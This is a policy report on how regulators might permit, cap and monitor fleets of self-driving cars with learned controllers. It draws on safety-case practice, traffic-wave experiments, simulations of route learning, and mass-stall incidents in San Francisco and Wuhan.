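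An authorization under the Act specifies the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself, so district D and daylight could be written directly into it. Permits for passenger pilots similarly state the area, the vehicles, an expiry date within five years and any conditions the government attaches. Pilots can start before the full authorization scheme does. Under the government's code of practice for trials, the organization running one should write a safety case and publish a shortened version. A pilot permit can therefore rest on a narrower claim, for example one that assumes a safety driver on board, and the pilot can produce evidence for the next claim.

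### A developer's case in use

Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five supporting claims cover normal driving, faults in the vehicle, learning from problems, misuse and unavoidable events, and the company's trustworthiness. Aurora published this structure but not most of the evidence, so outsiders can't check whether it has proved the claims.

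The company used the case to decide when to remove its drivers. In spring 2025 it declared the case complete for a route between Dallas and Houston and started driverless runs, at first by day and in good weather. It added night driving that summer after further validation. This resembles the example of district D, with darkness as a condition that needs its own evidence.

Before the launch, Aurora also told investors what percentage of the safety case was complete. Such a figure is useful for managing a project, but it measures finished work rather than safety. The missing 1% of a case may be a form or a test that would have stopped the launch.

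Paccar, which makes the trucks Aurora uses, then asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed within weeks of the launch, though it said its system didn't need the observer. Aurora had accepted the safety case it wrote before an important partner was convinced.

### Tightening and widening a permit

A safety case written before launch contains predictions that can be tested against driving data. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015) that engineers link the claims to live data and revise the argument as the data change. Engineers usually make this link with a safety performance indicator. For district D, the indicator might be the number of serious near misses per 100,000 km, predicted to be no more than ten.

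Twenty taxis that each drive 200 km a day cover 100,000 km in 25 days. Suppose the regulator tightens the permit after 16 or more near misses in that period and considers widening it after four or fewer. If near misses occur independently, these are the chances of each result:

| True near misses per 100,000 km | Chance of tightening | Chance of widening |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.1% | 44% |
| 10 | 5% | 3% |
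| 20 | 84% | under 0.1% |

If a new software version doubled the crash rate, the regulator would probably know within a month. But at a rate of one crash per million km, a month's driving would produce only 0.1 crashes on average, too few to reveal the change.

The small error rates add up when the regulator reviews the results every 25 days. Over a year of 14 periods, a fleet that exactly meets its prediction has about a 50% chance of at least one undeserved tightening of its limits and a 34% chance of at least one undeserved widening. It makes sense to require stronger evidence before widening, because an undeserved widening puts people at risk, while an undeserved tightening means fewer rides for the company. If the regulator waits for two good periods in a row before widening the limits, the chance of an undeserved widening falls to about 1% a year.

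Good results in daylight can justify adding cars under the same conditions, or lifting a restriction that the regulator imposed after a bad month. They don't support driving at night, because new conditions need new tests.

The indicator also has to predict crashes. A European Commission study, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, tested several measures on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The estimated time to collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5.

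A measure with this score is good enough to follow a trend across a fleet, but not nearly good enough to judge a single event. It might catch 80% of crashes while also flagging 20% of normal stretches of driving. With one crash per 10,000 normal stretches, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every crash. The data also came from human drivers, so the results may not carry over to robotaxis. For example, a robotaxi that always keeps a long gap would do well on the distance measure even if it handled cyclists coming from the side badly.

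The Commission wants the next version of the UN rules to include indicators of this kind and to set out explicitly how findings on the road lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a quite different approach, based on an audited management system for AI, that would let companies update models without re-approval. This would suit companies that retrain often. But an audit of the process can't show that a particular retrained network still detects pedestrians at 30 metres, so at least the tests that support the operating conditions should be repeated after retraining.

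### Companies arguing for themselves

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. When the contractor handed the work over, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

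Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous. This bias is more worrying for an opaque controller, because a reviewer can't find hazards missing from the safety case by reading the software.

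Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases". Assurance 2.0, an approach by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, includes a search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, so a case with no recorded doubts looks unfinished rather than strong. For district D, the regulator could pay a separate team to look for the scene that the car handles worst, which seems a better remedy than a longer document.

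Independent assessors help, but they mostly examine evidence that the company produced. California's dispute with Cruise over safety information shows the risk of relying on that evidence. The problem may get worse when one firm supplies the driving system and another builds the car. Britain has warned the UN group that separate approvals for suppliers could lead to withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. An assessor with a private set of test scenes depends less on the company's honesty and doesn't need access to the controller's weights.

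The remaining complaint is that a safety case rarely states how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposals for calculating this confidence and showed that the proposed methods could give implausible results. Adding up the doubts, as in the example of the five sub-claims, avoids false precision because it gives only a worst case, but someone still has to judge each doubt. And 75% confidence that a claim is true can't replace $r$ in the formula for a fleet cap, because it is not a crash rate.

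For this reason, a safety case is better suited to setting limits on speeds, hours and streets than on the number of cars. The argument still depends on fleet size, usually through an unstated assumption. The company tested its car among human drivers behaving as they do now. With 20 robotaxis in district D, traffic would still be much like that, but with 5,000, the car would mostly encounter other cars running the same controller.

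## How do outcomes change as the share of learned controllers rises?

A controller that drives well alone can still make traffic worse when thousands of copies share the road, because each copy changes the traffic the others encounter. The effects rarely grow linearly with the controllers' share of traffic. On a test track, one carefully driven car among about 20 removed a traffic wave. In simulations, fleets that learn their routes together can lengthen other drivers' journeys or never settle into a stable pattern of routes. Almost all the evidence on shares above 5% comes from simulation.

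### How a small disturbance grows

Suppose the first car in a line briefly slows by 0.5 m/s. The driver behind reacts a little late and slows by slightly more, say 0.525 m/s. The ratio, 1.05, is the gain. If every car has this gain, the disturbance grows by a factor of about 2.7 over 20 cars and about 19 over 60, where the slowdown exceeds 9 m/s. With a gain of 0.95, it shrinks to about a third over 20 cars. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass back along it.

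A test of one car can easily miss the difference, because the car slows by 0.525 m/s in one case and 0.475 m/s in the other, and a passenger would notice neither. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, is string-unstable and makes traffic waves worse.

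In mixed traffic the gains multiply. If a share $p$ of the cars has gain $g_c$ and the human drivers have gain $g_h$, the average gain per car is $g_c^{\,p}\,g_h^{\,1-p}$. With $g_h$ above 1 and $g_c$ below 1, disturbances shrink when

$$p > \frac{\ln g_h}{\ln g_h - \ln g_c}$$

In this simple model, traffic waves die out once the share of controllers passes a threshold, which depends heavily on the controllers' gain. If human drivers have a gain of 1.05, controllers with a gain of 0.95 have to make up 49% of the traffic, while controllers with a gain of 0.5 need only 6.6%, or one car in 15. If the controllers' gain is above 1, no share is enough. Real traffic is more complicated because the gain varies with speed and a wave stops growing once the cars in it have stopped.

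### One car on a ring

In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive around a 230-metre ring with no junctions or lane changes. Although nobody had braked for any outside reason, small variations in speed grew from car to car until a stop-and-go wave travelled backwards around the ring.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars and controlled the speed of one of them. A ring is a demanding test because the disturbance returns on every lap. If 20 human drivers amplify it 2.7 times, the remaining car has to cut it to less than 38%. It can do so by driving at the traffic's average speed and letting the gap ahead open and close.

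None of the controllers was learned. Two were hand-written programs, and the third was a trained human who tried to hold a set speed. The table compares each run's first wave with its best controlled period.

| Who controlled the car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a set speed | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained human driver | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
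| Program that estimated the average speed | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

The human driver's success suggests that driving style matters more than the technology. The first program worked best when set to 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s, its target speed was faster than the traffic, and the wave came back.

The reductions in braking and fuel use are convincing, but the gain in traffic flow is less convincing. After Stern and colleagues switched off the first program, the ring carried 2,133 vehicles an hour, more than the 2,085 in the best controlled period. The drivers may have been getting used to the track. They had also been told to close any gap that opened, which encourages traffic waves. Still, the experiment showed a threshold effect with real cars when just under 5% of them were controlled, although on a single lane where nobody could cut in.

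### Learned controllers at higher shares

In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to control cars on a simulated ring road. One network had two layers of three units each, and its only inputs were the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two. It controlled one car in 22, which was enough to remove the stop-and-go waves and bring traffic on a 260-metre ring close to 4.82 m/s, the speed of perfectly even flow. One of Stern and colleagues' hand-written programs reached 4.15 m/s in the same simulation. The network also worked on rings somewhat shorter and longer than those used in training.

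One controlled car is enough to remove a wave, but adding more raised the average speed further. On a 230-metre ring with 22 cars, speed settled at 3.70 m/s with three controlled cars and at 4.44 m/s with 11. The speed rose because consecutive controlled cars learned to follow one another more closely than human drivers do. This further gain also relied on a single network that received every car's position and speed, information that no current robotaxi has.

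On a figure-eight track with an intersection in the middle, the benefit per controlled car fell as more cars were controlled. Controlling one of the 14 cars raised average speed by 57%, and controlling all 14 raised it by 150%, so the other 13 added an average of about seven percentage points each.

Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that learned controllers beat human driving by at least 40% at shares of 5–10%, but their results table lists a gain of only 4% for three cars out of 22. The two figures seem to use different baselines. For a two-lane ring, the paper compares the result with perfectly even flow, which is much harder to beat than stop-and-go traffic. All the simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model with some random noise, and real drivers would react to unusual gaps in ways the model doesn't include.

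### Jams, bottlenecks and open road

Knowing the share at which a controller helps is of little use without also knowing the traffic conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) tested a controller designed for low speeds in three kinds of simulated traffic. At a bottleneck, it raised the number of vehicles getting through by up to 15% and their speed by up to 9%. In a travelling wave, it improved fuel economy by up to 23% but lowered average speed by 2%. In free-flowing traffic, it cut speed by 28%.

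Jang and colleagues kept the first controller from slowing free-flowing traffic by switching to a second learned controller above 60 mph. Capping the first controller's share would have worked poorly, because any share large enough to matter would still have slowed that traffic. These simulations compare traffic conditions rather than shares, so they don't show whether the bottleneck benefit levels off as the share rises.

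The reward for an earlier version of the controller counted only the fuel that the controlled car used. Some of the resulting controllers saved fuel in that car without reducing the fuel use of the traffic as a whole, so they would have looked successful in a test of that car alone. When Jang and colleagues changed the reward to include the 24 cars behind, fuel economy across the whole group improved by 20% in simulation.

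### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, tested its controllers in morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A human steered each car, and the automation controlled only its speed. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central server sent each car a target speed based on traffic further ahead, and an onboard controller carried it out. In the Nissans that Jang and colleagues describe, the learned controller adjusted the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control, which still maintained the distance to the vehicle ahead.

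On Monday, more than 80 Nissans ran the ordinary cruise control. Bad weather kept the fleet off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 ran the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday, although the central server responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. On Friday, all 100 vehicles ran the learned controller. A system of 276 cameras tracked every vehicle on 4.2 miles of the road.

While planning the test, Ameli and colleagues found that their cars could together cause congestion that a single car would not. They first considered sending all the cars around one loop, which would have added about 176 cars an hour at each set of traffic lights. At one exit, only 355 vehicles an hour were already making the left turn that the test cars would take. The test cars would have made up a third of the traffic making that turn and probably caused a long queue, so the team split them between two routes.

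Their share on the highway was much lower. Controlled cars account for about 1% of the data points, but the data cover both directions and include several hours when few of them were driving. If the four westbound lanes together carried 6,000 vehicles an hour, 176 controlled cars an hour would be about 3% of the flow, which is a rough estimate for the peak.

Jang and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car. They couldn't measure it directly because nobody knows how traffic would have flowed on those mornings without the controlled cars, and traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison. Speeds varied less and vehicles used less fuel close behind a controlled car. In slower traffic on Friday morning, a measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between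 300 and 600 metres.

This pattern fits the theory, but it has other possible explanations. The controlled cars kept to certain lanes and drove in loops, so traffic close behind them may have differed from other traffic even without the controllers. That traffic was also slower on average, possibly because of the smoothing. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them. A cleaner test would switch the controllers on and off at random times during the same rush hour.

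*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a related test in which a single car with a hand-written controller, driving in one of the four lanes, reduced speed oscillations. Neither road test compared enough shares to show how the benefit changes as the share rises. In simulation, Jang and colleagues improved fuel economy by 9% at a share of 4% and by 13% at 5%, but they used a different traffic recording for each share, so the increase doesn't show the effect of one more percentage point. The simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, in which a 10% share smoothed more waves than 4%, are better evidence that the benefit continues to grow in that range.

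### Fleets that learn their routes together

Route choices affect traffic across whole districts and over hours. In a simple model, 1,000 drivers choose between two identical roads each morning. A road with $x$ cars takes $10 + x/50$ minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 20-minute trip. If a share $p$ of the cars runs the same controller, which picks whichever road was faster the day before, those cars all take the same road, slow it down, and switch together the next day. If the human drivers stay evenly split, the average trip is $10p^2$ minutes longer.

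| Share of controlled cars | Cars on each road | Trip times | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 525 and 475 | 20.5 and 19.5 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| 50% | 750 and 250 | 25 and 15 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Ten times the share causes 100 times the delay. In a trial at 5%, the delay would disappear in the ordinary variation of traffic.

Real learning methods are more sophisticated than this rule but can have similar trouble. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated human drivers alongside cars that learned routes simultaneously. Even in trivial cases, the learned policies often failed to reach the best solution or needed very long training. They argue that training only in simulation is unreliable because there is no accurate model of how people choose routes. Training on real streets could disrupt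 traffic while human drivers adapt.

*RouteRL* (2025) describes the software for such experiments. Human drivers first learn their routes over 100 simulated days. Automated cars then replace a chosen share of these drivers and train together, and the simulation runs for another 100 days to test the result. On a small network based on Cologne, introducing the automated cars could increase the human drivers' travel times.

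What the cars aim for can matter as much as their share. Psarou and Gaweł (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, note that selfish cars may need the equivalent of years of commuting to find good routes. They added marginal cost, the delay each car imposes on everyone else, to the reward. In the two-road example, one more car on the road with 525 vehicles spends about 20.5 minutes travelling and adds 10.5 minutes of delay spread over the others. With this cost included, the learning methods found the best solution in their simulations, while the unmodified ones failed. (It wouldn't fix the two-road example by itself, because every controlled car would still pick the same cheaper road.)

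But *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. In that simulation, cars with self-serving goals improved traffic overall, and cars with an "altruistic" goal made it worse. The two studies define concern for others differently and use different set-ups, so neither settles which goals are better for traffic. A regulator could still conclude that an unselfish-sounding reward does not guarantee a good result. These simulations mostly compare goals and learning methods, so they offer little evidence for a particular share of learned controllers at which benefits turn into harm.

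### Robotaxis and empty miles

A robotaxi can increase traffic even when its controller works correctly, because it drives empty to its next passenger, to a charger or to a busier area. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) cites California data showing that Waymo's cars spent 44% of their driving time without passengers in late 2025. That is about 47 minutes of empty driving for every hour with a passenger.

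If robotaxis replaced private car trips one for one, a 5% share of trips would increase total driving time by about 4%, and a 50% share would increase it by 39%. Driving time rises in proportion to the share, but delay rises faster. A standard road-planning formula multiplies the travel time on an empty road by $1 + 0.15\,(v/c)^4$, where $v$ is the traffic and $c$ is the road's capacity. On a road already at capacity, traffic adds 15% to the travel time. With the extra driving, that would rise to 17.5% at a 5% share and 56% at a 50% share, so ten times the share adds about 17 times as much delay.

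This calculation is probably too pessimistic for a large fleet. A company with more cars can usually find one closer to the next passenger, and private cars also drive around looking for parking. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) simulated automated shuttles in Atlanta and found that they reduced empty kilometres, especially in larger fleets. But those shuttles pool passengers, so the result may not apply to ordinary robotaxis. Cheap rides could also attract people who would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that automated fleets could cut US fuel consumption by as much as 40% or raise it by as much as 100%, depending on such factors.

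*Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) notes that current on-demand services can worsen congestion because of empty driving. Its model is used to plan where robotaxis drive and how the fleet is used together, since a robotaxi company controls both. This approach also makes sense for regulators. To limit congestion, a city such as London could allow more robotaxis in the suburbs than in the centre, or limit empty driving at rush hour without capping the total number of cars.

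### What share limit would each result support?

Some of these findings point to a minimum share rather than a cap, because a few scattered cars bring no noticeable benefit.

| Result | Where | Shape | Limit it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car on a ring (Stern and colleagues) | Test track, no learned controller | Threshold | A minimum of about 5% in dense single-lane traffic |
| More cars on a ring (Wu and colleagues) | Simulation | Wave gone with 1 car in 22, speed still rising at 50% | No cap, provided the cars can coordinate |
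| Figure-eight track (Wu and colleagues) | Simulation | Saturating | A minimum of about 7%, with less benefit from each further car |
| Interstate 24 (Jang and colleagues) | Public road | Unknown | Further trials at a few per cent, but neither a cap nor a minimum |
| Learned routes (Psarou and colleagues) | Simulation | Unknown; better or worse depending on the goal | A low cap on cars that learn together, until tests at higher shares succeed |
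| Empty robotaxis (*Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*) | Real driving times, calculated delay | Linear in driving time, steeper in delay | A limit on empty driving on busy roads |

A low fleet cap is supposed to allow time to prove a benefit, but it can prevent that benefit by keeping the share of learned controllers below the minimum needed. This doesn't mean that a regulator should force cars onto the road. A regulator with a low cap could let the fleet concentrate on one highway at rush hour, so that its local share is high enough to show a benefit.

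The shares in the table are too imprecise to write into a permit, and they all concern traffic flow. None of these experiments measured crash rates at different shares, though smoother traffic may well reduce crashes.

### Why 5% doesn't predict 50%

If cars with learned controllers make up 5% of traffic and are spread at random, the chance that three cars in a row all have them is one in 8,000. On a highway carrying 6,000 vehicles an hour, that happens less than once an hour at any given point. At a 50% share, the chance is one in eight. A trial at 5% therefore provides almost no evidence about how the controllers respond to one another.

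Benefits and drawbacks can also grow at different rates. The longest gap setting on the Nissans on Interstate 24 was about two seconds. Suppose human drivers leave 1.2 seconds, and all the cars are five metres long and travel at 20 m/s. A lane of human drivers then carries about 2,480 vehicles an hour. If 5% of the cars use the two-second gap, the lane carries 2.7% fewer, a small loss in exchange for eliminating stop-and-go waves. If 50% do, it carries 22% fewer, with no waves left to eliminate. The net effect could easily turn from a benefit into a loss somewhere in between. Wu and colleagues' controllers learned to leave shorter gaps at high shares, which would raise capacity but leave less room for a mistake.

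Learned controllers may also not have been trained to respond correctly to copies of themselves. Jang and colleagues trained their controller at a 4% share, so its training would not have covered traffic at a 50% share. An engineer can calculate whether a line of identical cars is stable if the controller is a readable formula, but has to test the line if the controller is an opaque network.

Measuring the gain doesn't require a large fleet, because ten copies in a row on a test track have a local share of 100%. If the car in front of them slows by 1 m/s, the last one will slow by about 1.6 m/s if the gain is 1.05, or 0.6 m/s if it is 0.95, a difference that is easy to detect. A regulator could ask for this test, at several speeds and strengths of braking, before letting the share rise on public roads. The test wouldn't measure how 5,000 cars choose their routes or where they wait for passengers.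 To study those effects, a city would have to raise the share in steps and measure travel times and empty driving at each one.

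## What happens when many copies fail together?

Vehicles that run the same software can fail at the same moment for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. A city that copes with one stalled robotaxi a day may not cope with 100 in one evening, even if the yearly total is the same. Mass stoppages have happened in San Francisco and Wuhan, though nobody has shown that a learned controller caused either.

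### The same average, a much larger spread

Suppose each of $N$ vehicles has a probability $p$ of stalling on a given day. Count a stall as 1 and a normal day as 0, so that each vehicle contributes a variance of $p(1-p)$. If the correlation between any two vehicles is $c$, each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs adds another $c\,p(1-p)$. The variance of the daily number of stalls is therefore

$$Np(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(N-1)c\bigr)$$

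With 1,000 vehicles and $p = 0.001$, the expected number of stalls is one a day, whatever the correlation $c$. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1 if the vehicles fail independently and about 10 if $c = 0.1$.

In the simplest pattern with a correlation of 0.1, a shared fault stops about 100 of the 1,000 cars on roughly one day in 100, and no cars stall on the other days. If failures were independent, a day with ten or more stalls would occur about once in 25,000 years.

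When shared faults are rare, $c$ is roughly the fraction of stalls caused by shared faults multiplied by the fraction of the fleet that each shared fault stops. If shared faults cause half of all stalls and each fault stops a fifth of the fleet, $c$ is about 0.1.

| Vehicles | Expected stalls per day | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
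| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 50 |

A regulator could learn almost nothing about $c$ from a trial with ten cars, because the two standard deviations are nearly the same. They differ more in a large fleet, where only independent failures average out.

Whether failures happen together matters more for some harms than for others. A hundred scraped bumpers cost about the same whether they happen on one day or over a year, so a cap based on a risk budget, which limits the expected number, works well enough for them. Stalled cars compete for the same tow trucks, remote staff and road space, so 100 at once are much worse than 100 spread over 100 days.

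### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The outages began at around 1:09 p.m., and Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Republic World (2025) put Waymo's entire fleet at just over 2,500 vehicles across five metropolitan areas. The 1,500 figure probably counts some cars more than once, since 60% of the fleet is unlikely to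 have been in San Francisco.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, while a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed responses. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost contact with remote staff, which Waymo's account doesn't mention.

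The California Public Utilities Commission said it was looking into the incident, and the city's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. Waymo apologized there but declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per vehicle, or when it would add capacity. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the backlog explains most of the stalls.

### Wuhan, March 2026

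Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'* puts Baidu's fleet in the city at more than 500, so roughly a fifth of it stopped.

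Police said nobody was hurt. Passengers could open the doors, but GDN Online reports that some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles hitting the stationary cars.

The authorities first sent police and transport officials to the scene, where Apollo Go staff joined them. Police blamed a "system failure" while the investigation continued. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service told local media the problem involved "network abnormalities", but Baidu had not yet given an official explanation. A lost connection, a server fault and a bad software update could all look the same to people on the street, but each would need a different remedy.

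### Recalls of a whole fleet

A software recall usually covers every vehicle with the faulty version, including those that have never shown the fault. Waymo's construction-zone recall, for example, covered nearly 3,900 cars, almost its entire fleet.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes two other recalls. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. A diagnostic function had mistaken a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. The recall covered three vehicles. California withdrew the company's permit, then reinstated it by late 2022 on condition that a safety driver was on board. Federal regulators also investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked too hard and other drivers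 ran into them. They closed the investigation in August 2024 after Cruise issued a software recall.

Identical software also makes repairs easier. A company can correct the same mistake in 3,900 cars within days, which nobody can do with 3,900 human drivers. Waymo responded to the power cut with an update that gives its whole fleet information about regional outages, though if that update contains a mistake, every car will have it.

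### Which part failed?

| Event | Vehicles | Most likely cause | Did the learned controller fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut | More than 1,500 reported stalls | Too many requests for remote staff, perhaps also lost connections | Possibly, if it sent requests it didn't need to |
| Wuhan stoppage | At least 100 | "System failure", perhaps in the network | Unknown |
| Waymo construction-zone recall | Nearly 3,900 | Driving software or maps | Possibly |
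| Pony.ai recall | 3 | Rounding error in a diagnostic function | No |
| Cruise braking recall | Whole fleet | Miscalculation in the driving software | Possibly |

A car whose controller could be fully inspected would also have stalled in San Francisco if it had to wait for an answer from the same overloaded staff. A safety case for a large fleet therefore has to cover the servers, mobile network, maps and staff as well as the controller.

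Outsiders can also exploit a shared weakness. In 2023, activists immobilized robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, and a trick that works on one car will probably work on every car with the same controller.

### Releasing software in stages

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it in a few cars first. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, 40 cars running the new version for a week cover about 38,000 miles. A fault that appears once per 100,000 miles has a 32% chance of showing up in that week. If 400 cars then run the new version for another week, the chance of the fault showing up in that second week is 98%.

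This staged rollout keeps most of the fleet on the old version for two weeks. That delay is reasonable for a new feature but bad for an urgent safety fix. The rollout also has almost no chance of revealing a fault that causes one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

A trial with 40 cars would not have prevented the San Francisco stoppage either. A large power cut would have had to happen during the trial, and even then 40 cars would not have overloaded the remote staff. A company has to test for that kind of failure at full scale, for example by simulating requests from 1,000 cars at once and measuring how long the staff take to answer.

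### Running several versions

A fleet could also run several versions of its software permanently. In the example of 1,000 cars with $c = 0.1$, splitting them between two versions whose failures are unrelated lowers the standard deviation of daily stalls from about 10 to 7. Ten such versions would lower it to 3.3. The expected number of stalls stays at one a day, but a fault in one version can stop only the cars running it.

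Running several different versions of a controller slows the collection of evidence about each one. At Waymo's recent pace of driving, one unchanged version needs about 16 months to show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. If ten versions shared the miles, each would need more than 13 years. A company would also have to maintain and test all ten.

The versions' failures are also likely to be correlated if they learned from the same recordings and use the same cameras. If the correlation is 0.05 between cars with different versions and 0.1 between cars with the same one, splitting the fleet in two lowers the standard deviation only to 8.7. If both versions depend on the same remote staff, the split doesn't protect against a failure like the one in San Francisco. I think diversity is more useful in the supporting systems, where adding a second mobile network or server location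 sacrifices little evidence about driving.

### Capping copies instead of companies

A regulator could base a cap on how many stalled cars a city can deal with. If a shared fault stops a fraction $s$ of the copies and crews can clear $K$ cars in the longest acceptable time, the most copies the city can accept is

$$N_{\max} = \frac{K}{s}$$

Suppose crews can clear 30 cars within an hour. If a shared fault stops a fifth of the fleet, roughly as in Wuhan, the cap is 150 cars. If it stops the whole fleet, the cap is 30. A company could raise its cap by paying for more recovery crews, or by showing that most of its cars can pull over without help when they lose their connection.

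A cap on copies of the same software requires the regulator to decide what counts as different software. Otherwise, a company could retrain its network slightly, give the result a new version number and claim a second allowance. Nobody can inspect two opaque networks to see whether they share a fault, so the regulator should count them as one version unless tests show that they fail in different situations. Tests can't cover every situation, so even then the regulator should be cautious about granting a full second allowance.

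A cap on cars per version does little about a local event that affects every version, such as a flood or power cut. A limit on cars per district works better. If half of a 1,000-car fleet is in an area that loses power, 500 cars may need help, but a limit of 200 cars in that area would keep the number to 200 at most. Passengers in the busiest districts would wait longer, and some cars would drive farther empty to reach them. California's rules already allow such a limit. A district limit can't contain a software fault, though, because the fault affects cars everywhere.

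### How many remote staff are enough?

A simple model shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose ten remote workers support 1,000 cars. Each worker can answer one request a minute, so together they can handle 600 an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends a request every five hours, which adds up to 200 requests an hour and keeps the workers busy a third of the time.

During a power cut, each car sends a request after every 30 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 600 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 100 minutes on average. It drives for 30 of those minutes and waits for the other 70, so about 700 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment. This happens even though the cars are all following their instructions and the staff are answering at full speed.

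Avoiding this would take at least 34 workers, or one for about every 30 cars. China's guide sets a ratio of one operator for every three cars, which would require 334. Most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day, and paying them would remove much of the saving from driverless cars. A company could share staff between cities to handle power cuts, which rarely affect several cities at once, but a software fault could affect several at the same time.

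Even a generous ratio doesn't help if the mobile network is down, so cars need a way to get out of traffic without a connection. Waymo chose to reduce the need for help by letting its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should prevent stalls, but the confirmation checks existed for safety, so the company needs to show that removing some of them doesn't cause crashes.

### Two minutes to clear an area

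California lets local emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area electronically. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the order and keep its other cars from entering. Violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. The legislature passed the underlying law in 2024, before the power cut.

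The company must send its instruction within two minutes, but the cars can take longer to leave. The order imposes little burden and should keep working cars away from a fire. It can't move a car that has stalled or lost its connection, so it would have been of limited use in Wuhan. First responders could move such a car themselves, but San Francisco officials object that this takes responders away from emergencies, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged the point.

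California will also collect data that could be used to estimate $c$. According to the California State Assembly, the department has until now learned of stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how many minutes each immobilized car stood still, whether it blocked emergency vehicles, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time.

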